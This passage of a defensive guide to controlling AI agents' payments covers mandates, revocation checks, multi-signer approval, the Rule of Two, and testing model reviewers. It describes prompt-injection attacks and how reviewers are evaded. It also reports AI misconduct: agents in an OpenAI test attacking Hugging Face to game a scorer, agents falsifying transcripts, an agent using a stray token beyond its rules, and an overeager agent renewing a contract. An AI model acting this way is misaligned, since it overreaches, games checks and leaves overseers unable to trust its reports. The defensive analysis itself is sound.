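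| The agent signs | Nothing | Closed mandates for a purchase within those limits |
| The verifiers check | The user's signature and the link to the checkout | The same link, both sets of signatures and every limit that applies |

Verification must happen in ordinary code, even if a language model handles the rest of the merchant's side. AP2 also recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task.

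Harrow would have to sign each invoice as a checkout for this to work, and a small printer that emails its bills probably doesn't do that. If it did, the company could limit the mandate to Harrow's merchant identifier, and a checkout signed by the thief would fail verification. An email about a new bank account would then have no effect on the payment.

### What independent tests found

Kodathala and colleagues attacked the limits in version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference code. The limits on payee, currency and the amount of a single payment held every time, but the cumulative budget did not. That budget works only if the developer who builds AP2 into a product records past payments.

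The AP2 specification includes a rule meant to prevent an agent from using one open mandate for several checkouts. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a rejection for the first. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv et al., 2026) puts the duty on the verifiers instead. Under its security requirements, a closed mandate can authorise only one execution. An open mandate can authorise several purchases only if its terms allow recurring use and all its cumulative limits still hold. Checking those limits requires a record of earlier purchases, so a company that wants to use a mandate every month should find out who keeps that record.

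They also looked at what can go wrong before anyone signs. They listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying it. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight. The results therefore show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against real products.

Their main finding is that a valid signature doesn't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. The agent drafts the mandate after reading catalogues, tool results and messages from other agents, none of which AP2's signatures cover. Agent Step-Up avoids part of this problem because its gateway writes the grant, but the gateway still starts from a call the agent proposed. In AP2, the user has to notice a wrong payee or an unsuitable limit when checking the mandate on the trusted surface.

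In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed AP2 and three other payment protocols with Tamarin, the tool also used to check Agent Step-Up's design. They checked, for example, whether one credential could cause several payments and whether a service could be delivered without payment. Across 86 cases, they reproduced 46 known or calibration results and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. Often, steps that were each valid combined into an outcome that didn't match the authorisation. The 40 inconsistencies cover all four protocols and come from formal models, so they are not a count of working attacks on AP2.

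### When permission changes before the payment

Suppose the gate approves a payment under the bookkeeper's grant and puts it in a queue. Harrow then phones to say that criminals have taken over its account ending in 4417, and the bookkeeper revokes the grant. If the gate doesn't check the grant again before sending the payment, it will send it on permission that she has withdrawn.

Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes checking permission at the moment an effect becomes permanent. His system, CommitGate, requires one complete and current justification for the exact action. For a payment to Harrow, the justification could consist of these claims:

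| Claim | What it says about the payment | Who could issue it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The bookkeeper's permission is still in force and covers it | The approval service |
| Premise | Harrow's account on file is the one she saw | The accounting system |
| Dependency | Any earlier step, such as confirming delivery, is complete | The purchasing system |
| Binding | The request matches the payment she permitted | The payment system |
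| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the task | The system that runs the agent's tasks |

Trusted code collects each claim directly from its issuer. The agent can pass along only an identifier for the justification, because the emails it reads could influence anything it carries. Signatures would stop the agent from forging a claim, but it could still combine genuine claims that don't belong together, which Santos-Grueiro calls *evidence pooling*.

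For example, suppose the bookkeeper gives approval A when Harrow's supplier record is at version 7. Someone then edits the record, which becomes version 8. The bookkeeper gives approval B for version 8 but then revokes it, and approval A is still in force. A checker that tests separately for a live approval and for an approval that matches the current record will find A for the first test and B for the second. It will allow the payment even though no live approval covers version 8.

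The careless checker requires only that, for each type of claim *s*, some justification *J* supplies a valid one:

*∀s ∃J: valid(J, s)*.

CommitGate requires a single justification to supply them all:

*∃J ∀s: valid(J, s)*.

To enforce this, each issuer names the justification in the claim it signs. If one justification becomes invalid but another complete one remains, the action can still go ahead. Pooling has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so nobody knows whether it happens in practice.

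### Closing the gap between the check and the effect

The final permission check and the action have to happen in one indivisible step, or the permission could change in between. This is fairly simple when one system holds both the approval and the record that the action changes. It is harder for a payment, because the company's approval service can't lock the bank's database.

For such cases, the approval service issues a *reservation*, a short-lived permission to perform one exact action once. The receiving service uses it up in the same step as it makes the change. Revoking the original grant doesn't cancel a reservation that the approval service has already issued. If reservations last *τ* seconds and each system's clock is within *ε* seconds of a common time, an action can still go through up to

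*τ + 2ε*

seconds after the approval service issues one. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the bookkeeper's revocation could arrive up to 1.002 seconds too late.

Very short reservations can expire before the receiving service uses them. In tests across two cloud machines, with each request changing a different record, 96.75% of actions finished when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, and effectively all finished when they lasted 300 milliseconds. This works only if the bank accepts reservations. Otherwise, the gate should check the grant immediately before it sends the payment request, although a small gap will remain between the check and the payment.

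Santos-Grueiro compared several kinds of check in 300 runs, using an approval service and a separate service that held support tickets. Every run of a given combination had the same result:

| What happened to the approval | Check only the ticket's version | Recheck the approval and ticket before writing | CommitGate with a reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
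| Withdrawn before the check | Wrongly allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Withdrawn after the check | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Refused |
| Replaced by another valid approval | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An ordinary recheck is therefore much better than none, but it misses an approval withdrawn just before the write. In related tests, services that performed all of CommitGate's checks themselves were as safe as those using CommitGate, so the company wouldn't need it if its payment system could perform those checks. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

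He also tested whether agents would notice on their own that an approval had been withdrawn. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. When a relevant fact changed and nobody told the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without authority and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. A prompt notice cut these numbers to 1 and 0. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the number fell only from 26 to 15. Notifying the agent is worthwhile, but it can't help when the change comes after the agent has sent its request.

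Real products have had similar failures. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all of which the vendors have since fixed. In 12, the approval never covered the action the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of the script the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is across products.

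The company still has to choose which facts an approval depends on. Some of the tests tied an approval to every field in a record, so an edit to an unrelated field blocked legitimate changes. If the bookkeeper's grant depended on Harrow's whole supplier record, a new phone number would suspend it, so the grant should depend only on the account details. The check also can't use facts that nobody has recorded, so if Harrow tells no one about the criminals, the grant and the record will both look current.

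### Requiring more than one signer

A grant of 12,000 dollars may be too much for one person to approve. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, describe a policy for several signers as a list of *qualified signer sets*, which are groups whose signatures together authorise an action. If the company requires any two of the bookkeeper (*B*), the finance director (*F*) and the owner (*O*), the sets are

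*{B, F}, {B, O} and {F, O}*.

The gate accepts a proof if it is recent, matches the requested action and contains signatures from everyone in at least one set. Two signatures from the same person count once.

The *authority cut* is the size of the smallest qualified set:

*κ = min |Q|*, taken over all qualified sets *Q*.

The cut here is two, so a thief with one stolen credential can't produce a valid proof. If the company also let the owner approve alone when the others were away, the cut would fall to one, even though every other combination still needed two people.

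Zhu and colleagues tested this on 80 tasks in which an agent received approval claims that could be false. No false claim led to a completed action when fewer signers than the cut were compromised, but every false claim did when the number of compromised signers reached the cut. The result comes only from Llama 4 Maverick, because the other two candidates failed a preliminary test that could exclude a model for being cautious. It also largely follows from the design, since the gate accepts any valid proof and can't check whether the claim is true.

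Another of their experiments shows why the gate, not the model, should check the signatures. When given invalid proofs, Nemotron 3 Super requested the action in 52.1% of trials, Llama in 54.2%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, and the gate blocked every request.

Valid credentials can also make a model more likely to request an action without helping it tell whether the claim behind the action is true. In a smaller study, authenticated approvals made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to request an action that rested on a false claim, and the increase was similar when the claim was true.

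### When two approvers rely on the same evidence

The authority cut is a reliable count of the signers a thief must compromise only when the signers are independent. Zhu and colleagues assume that each signer controls a separate credential, and that honest signers don't sign unsupported false claims. The first assumption fails if the bookkeeper and the finance director can replace their passkeys through the same mailbox, because anyone who controls that mailbox can sign as both.

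The second can fail without anyone losing a credential. Suppose both signers read the thief's email, believe it and sign for the account ending in 9082. The gate receives two valid signatures, but the thief needed only one convincing email. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this case, but their bound doesn't apply when honest signers accept the same false evidence.

Suppose each of them would approve a forged notice 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve it in

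*0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04*

of cases, or 4%. But if the finance director is 90% likely to believe a forgery that has already convinced the bookkeeper, the figure is

*0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18*.

The second signature then prevents very few mistakes. Two language models that read the same card could have the same problem, especially if they are copies of one model.

The company can make the approvals more independent by giving each person something different to check. The bookkeeper could compare the notice with Harrow's earlier invoices while the finance director phones Harrow on the old number. If Harrow's staff wrongly confirm a false change 1% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the two checks fail independently, both approve a forgery in

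*0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002*

of cases, or one in 500. That is probably too much work for every invoice, but it is reasonable before changing Harrow's account on file or signing a new grant, because a mistake there would affect every payment that relies on it.

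## Deciding when the agent may act without asking

The company can now authorise a payment to Harrow through a fixed rule, the bookkeeper's signature on that one payment, or a standing grant. It still has to decide which of these each kind of action needs, and which actions the agent can take with no permission beyond the original request.

### Five questions, in order

For each kind of action, the builder can use the questions below to reach one of four outcomes: the agent acts freely, acts under a standing grant, asks each time, or never acts.

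| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does every route to this effect pass through the gate? | Continue | Never act |
| Do the details that matter come from trusted sources, or has someone promoted them? | Continue | Ask each time, or never act if the approver can't check them |
| Can someone undo the effect? | Act freely | Continue |
| Does a cap limit the worst loss? | Continue | Ask each time, or never act if one mistake could ruin the company |
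| Have attackers who know how the gate works tried and failed to get past it? | Act under a standing grant | Ask each time |

The question about routes comes first because the other answers are of little use without it. A cap on the payment tool doesn't limit an agent that can also log in to the bank. "Never act" means removing the saved login or the token until someone closes the route, because written rules didn't stop the agent at PocketOS.

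The question about details comes before the question of whether someone can undo the effect because people undo a mistake only if they notice it, and a false detail is hard to notice. If the agent replaced Harrow's account on file with the one ending in 9082, the company could reverse the edit in seconds, but nobody would think to do so until Harrow complained about an unpaid invoice. As an exception, the agent can use details from anywhere to fill in a draft that has no effect until someone releases it.

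Caps come before tests because a test can miss an attack, and the cap still limits the loss when that happens.

For the bookkeeper's agent, the answers might look like this:

| Action | What decides it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a ledger entry | Staff can discard the draft | Act freely |
| Pay Harrow's account ending in 4417 | The account is on file, and the grant has a cap | Act under a standing grant |
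| Pay the account ending in 9082 | The number came from an email | Ask each time, after a phone call to Harrow |
| Change Harrow's account on file | The new number comes from outside the company | Ask each time, with two signers |
| Add a bank user or an approver's device | It would open a route around the gate | Never act |

Harrow's invoice arrives by email, so the amount on it needs promotion too, for example by matching it with the purchase order. Until someone has seriously tried to break the gate, the bookkeeper should sign for every payment to 4417 as well.

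### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a much shorter test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should act only under supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by some other reliable check.

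Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's private messages to an attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The builder could let the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, give it no access to real data, or limit who it can write to. The bookkeeper's agent also has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, has access to the company's accounts and makes payments.

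The most practical criticism is that useful agents nearly always need all three properties. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* argues that people want agents that read their data, understand the outside world and take action. Meta's examples partly answer this, because they restrict a property without removing it. Its travel assistant searches the web, knows the user's private details and makes bookings, but Meta counts it as having only [A] and [B] because a person confirms each booking. Similarly, an agent that can pay only the accounts on file has a limited form of [C].

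Critics can also object that the diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe". An agent with no private data could still read a stranger's text and then delete a shared file. Meta's definition largely deals with this case, because [B] covers sensitive systems as well as private data, but the builder then has to know everything the agent can reach. The agent at PocketOS, for example, would have seemed to lack [B] until it found the stray token.

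An agent that reads only trusted text can also cause harm. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. It also acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs.

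The rule also depends on where a session begins. Meta allows an agent to browse the web first and gain access to internal systems later, if it loses the ability to communicate at that point. A fresh session removes [A] only if nothing untrusted carries over, but an agent's notes or summaries often contain text it read earlier.

The Rule of Two is a good quick check on a whole agent, but it doesn't distinguish between a payment to 4417 and one to 9082. The company needs to treat those payments differently, so it has to consider each kind of action separately.

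### When asking is worth the cost

Asking the bookkeeper takes her time, delays the payment and makes her a little less likely to read the next card. Whether it is worthwhile depends on these quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the proposed action is wrong;
- *L*, the loss that the company could not recover if it went ahead;
- *c*, the approver's catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions she would stop;
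- *a*, the cost of asking.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the company pays *a* and still loses *L* whenever the approver misses the mistake, so the expected cost is *a + (1 − c)pL*. Asking is cheaper when

*p × L × c > a*.

Suppose 1 in 2,000 of the agent's payments to familiar accounts is wrong, and the bookkeeper catches half of the wrong ones. For a payment of 4,800 dollars, asking saves

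*(1 ÷ 2,000) × 4,800 × 0.5 = 1.20 dollars*.

If 1 in 20 payments to new payees is wrong, asking saves

*(1 ÷ 20) × 4,800 × 0.5 = 120 dollars*.

These error rates are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own. A request that takes two minutes of the bookkeeper's time at 30 dollars an hour costs 1 dollar. At that cost, asking is barely worthwhile for the familiar account but clearly worthwhile for the new payee.

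The same rule implies that asking is worthwhile once the loss exceeds *L = a ÷ (pc)*, which is 4,000 dollars for a familiar account and 40 dollars for a new payee. A single threshold for all payments would therefore be a mistake. The company requires a signature above 4,000 dollars, which is reasonable for accounts it has paid before but a hundred times too high for new ones.

Only losses that the company can't recover count towards *L*. If Harrow would refund a duplicate payment, the company loses little more than the time it takes to arrange the refund.

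A low catch rate makes asking less useful without making it safer for the agent to act alone. If the bookkeeper caught only 13.6% of mistakes, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, asking about a new payee would save about 33 dollars and leave an expected loss of about 207 dollars. A phone call that exposes 99% of false accounts would save almost 238 dollars, so the company should put its effort into that check when a payee is new.

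### Why caps come before averages

The error rate of 1 in 2,000 applies to ordinary payments. If an attacker can steer the agent, the attacker picks the payment, so the probability that it is wrong is close to 1. The attacker can also choose the largest amount that needs no approval, or the kind of request that the approver is most likely to miss.

Suppose a thief manages to get an account into the supplier records, so that the gate treats it as familiar. The company asks only about payments above 4,000 dollars and has no cap on the total. The thief's false invoices then lead the agent to make 20 payments of 3,900 dollars. At the average error rate, the expected loss from 20 such payments is

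*20 × 3,900 ÷ 2,000 = 39 dollars*.

The actual loss is 78,000 dollars. Under the cost rule, the agent would not have asked about any of the payments, because asking would have saved less than a dollar on each.

A cap limits the loss whatever the error rate, but the company also has to consider how long a theft could go on. If the cap is 1,000 dollars a day and the company checks its bank statement every 30 days, a thief could take 30,000 dollars before anyone noticed. Checking every week would reduce that to 7,000 dollars.

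Caps on separate grants also add up. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If the bookkeeper signs a grant capped at 12,000 dollars for each of ten suppliers, the agent's maximum completed effect is 120,000 dollars, unless the gate also limits the total.

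Some losses are hard to cap. One email can disclose a whole customer list, and the company can't undo the disclosure. The gate could limit how many records leave the company, but even one record might do serious damage. Actions like these should require approval even if the average saving from review looks small under the cost rule.

Once the caps are in place, the cost rule can help the company decide what to ask about within them.

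### What a clean test record proves

A fixed rule that compares two account numbers is simple enough that someone can read it and test every branch. A model that reviews actions is too complex to check this way, so the company has to estimate the model's failure rate from trials.

If the reviewer's true failure rate is *q*, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials without failing is *(1 − q)^n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

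*q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*, or roughly *3 ÷ n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 40 | About 7% |
| 400 | About 0.7% |
| 6,000 | About 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

Even a gate that let through one attack in 15 would have about a 6% chance of passing all forty trials. The company would need about 6,000 trials without a failure to support the error rate in the earlier example.

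The trials also have to be independent. Auto mode had no failures in 720 attempts in Anthropic's prompt-injection test, which would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But they were repeats of only 72 scenarios. If repeats of a scenario nearly always have the same result, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 4%.

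Anthropic also says that the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't part of the test. An attacker who could practise on the newer models with auto mode running might do better, and the calculation above can't account for that. McKerchar cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 defences tested. He concludes that only tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence should count.

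Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, is closer to such a test. Apollo found attacks that auto mode missed and shared some of them, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic hadn't seen these attacks, the result is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples it had studied. A miss rate of 7% is still too high for the reviewer to be the only protection on payments.

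Records from real use provide evidence about ordinary mistakes. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode.

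Before letting the agent pay Harrow alone, the company should give its testers the gate's rules and code and let them retry after each failed attack. It should then fix the flaws they find and have them try new attacks.

### Where current products draw the line

Whether a coding agent must ask before acting usually depends on where it is acting. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's usual setting, in which the agent can read and edit files and run commands inside the project's folder, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Codex recommends this setting only for folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, and recommends read-only access for other folders. So what the agent may do without asking depends largely on whether people can undo its work.

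Anthropic says the agent in Claude Code's auto mode can edit files inside the project without a review, partly because people can inspect the edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the reviewer.

In both products, a model can answer most requests in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

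In tests on invented cases, the same reviewer caught 90.3% of actions where the agent went too far in trying to help. It caught 99.3% of injected attempts to run hostile code or send data out, but that rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious, but they also found ways to mislead the reviewer and don't offer it as a guarantee.

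Some limits don't depend on the user's consent. The Codex reviewer's policy denies actions of critical risk, and Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. Codex also requires approval for any call that a connected tool labels as destructive. That rule could miss a destructive call if the label is missing, so a company should classify its tools itself.

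Whether a browser agent asks first depends on the type of action, since most websites have no version control. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The agent "aims to" ask for confirmation before sending messages, submitting forms or changing data. Google holds the user responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

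These checks vary in strength. According to Google, quoted by 9to5Google, a fixed list of sensitive sites triggers a confirmation before the agent opens a banking page. Before a purchase, the agent only "will try to pause", which suggests that the pause depends on the model. Chrome also has a separate model that can veto an action. Google Cloud says this model receives only the action's metadata. Like Claude Code's reviewer, it would therefore probably miss a false account number in a payment the user expected.

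OpenAI widened its browser agent's permissions in stages. In July 2026, it limited ChatGPT's cloud browser to public pages, and tasks stopped if they required a login or payment. By August, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described how users could sign in to websites through a secure form. Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You* reports that the agent stops for approval before it submits forms, makes purchases or changes settings.

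Advice to users and companies follows the same pattern. Anthropic advises users of its browser agent to watch closely or consider approving each action when it involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommend that a person review every high-impact action, however confident the system is. They would let low-impact actions go ahead if the system's confidence is high.

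None of this advice would support letting the agent pay the account ending in 9082 without asking. The advice is less clear about the monthly payment to 4417. A fixed rule in the payment system could count as OpenAI's independent check, so a standing grant might be enough. The SANS and Amazon guidance would require a person to approve the payment if the company considers 4,800 dollars high-impact.

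### Harmful choices from clean inputs

An integrity label can show that no outsider influenced a call, but the agent may still have made a bad choice. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can continue processing invoices. Company policy may allow the supplier and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract.

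Every input in this example could be genuine, so the gate's provenance checks would pass. To stop the renewal, the gate has to check whether the renewal is part of the task. A grant that covers only payments for invoices already in the company's records would exclude the renewal.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it misjudges what an action will affect, planted text hijacks it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Only the hijacking requires hostile text. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

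In a much larger case in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score.

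METR attributes the attack to the agents' own efforts to pass, not to text planted by an outsider. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared service. Treating those messages as untrusted might have kept some agents from joining, but it wouldn't have stopped the agents that started looking for a way to cheat before they received any.

The question about trusted details therefore offers little protection when the agent itself is the problem. Closing ungated routes, keeping effects reversible and capping losses can still help because they work the same way whatever the agent's reasons. A model reviewer may also catch an overeager agent, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that theirs isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where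 the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A company therefore can't rely on the agent's own record of its work when deciding whether to keep trusting the agent. The gate and the bank should keep separate records that the agent can't edit.

### When to take autonomy away

The answers to the five questions can change after the company has given permission. An update may let a connector change data that it could previously only read. OpenAI recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it, and reassessing an agent whenever it gets new tools, data or autonomy, or runs somewhere new. A change of model should also prompt new tests, since the old results came from a different system.

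Other signs appear while the agent is working:

- The bank statement shows a payment that the gate has no record of.
- The agent looks for credentials that nobody gave it for the task, or tries to change the gate's rules or logs.
- The agent keeps proposing actions that the gate has blocked.
- Spending approaches a cap much faster than usual.
- Someone finds an attack that gets past the gate.
- The approver misses mistakes. The company could check this by occasionally sending her a test card with a false account number.

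An unrecorded payment or an attempt to alter the gate justifies suspending the agent immediately, even if the company has lost nothing. Repeated blocks are weaker evidence, because a badly written rule can also cause them. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. The SANS and Amazon guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent without waiting for a person to confirm when it crosses a set limit.

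Restoring or widening permission should be slower. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes that an agent's permissions can only shrink during a task. Widening them would require a review and apply only to later tasks. He warns against treating repeated refusals as a reason to relax a rule, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

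Stopping the agent doesn't cancel its authority. OpenAI points out that a token already issued to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and that revoking a token doesn't halt work already under way. The company using the agent therefore has to revoke the tokens, halt that work and hold any queued payments. It should decide in advance who can do this and what must happen before the agent resumes, and practise the procedure before giving the agent broad autonomy.

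Suppose the bookkeeper notices that the bank statement lists a payment of 960 dollars that the gate never handled. The company should stop the agent, replace the bank credential and look for the route the payment took. Cancelling Harrow's grant wouldn't be enough, because the payment didn't use it. Until someone closes the route, the agent can go back to drafting payments on a machine with no access to the bank, and the bookkeeper can make them herself.
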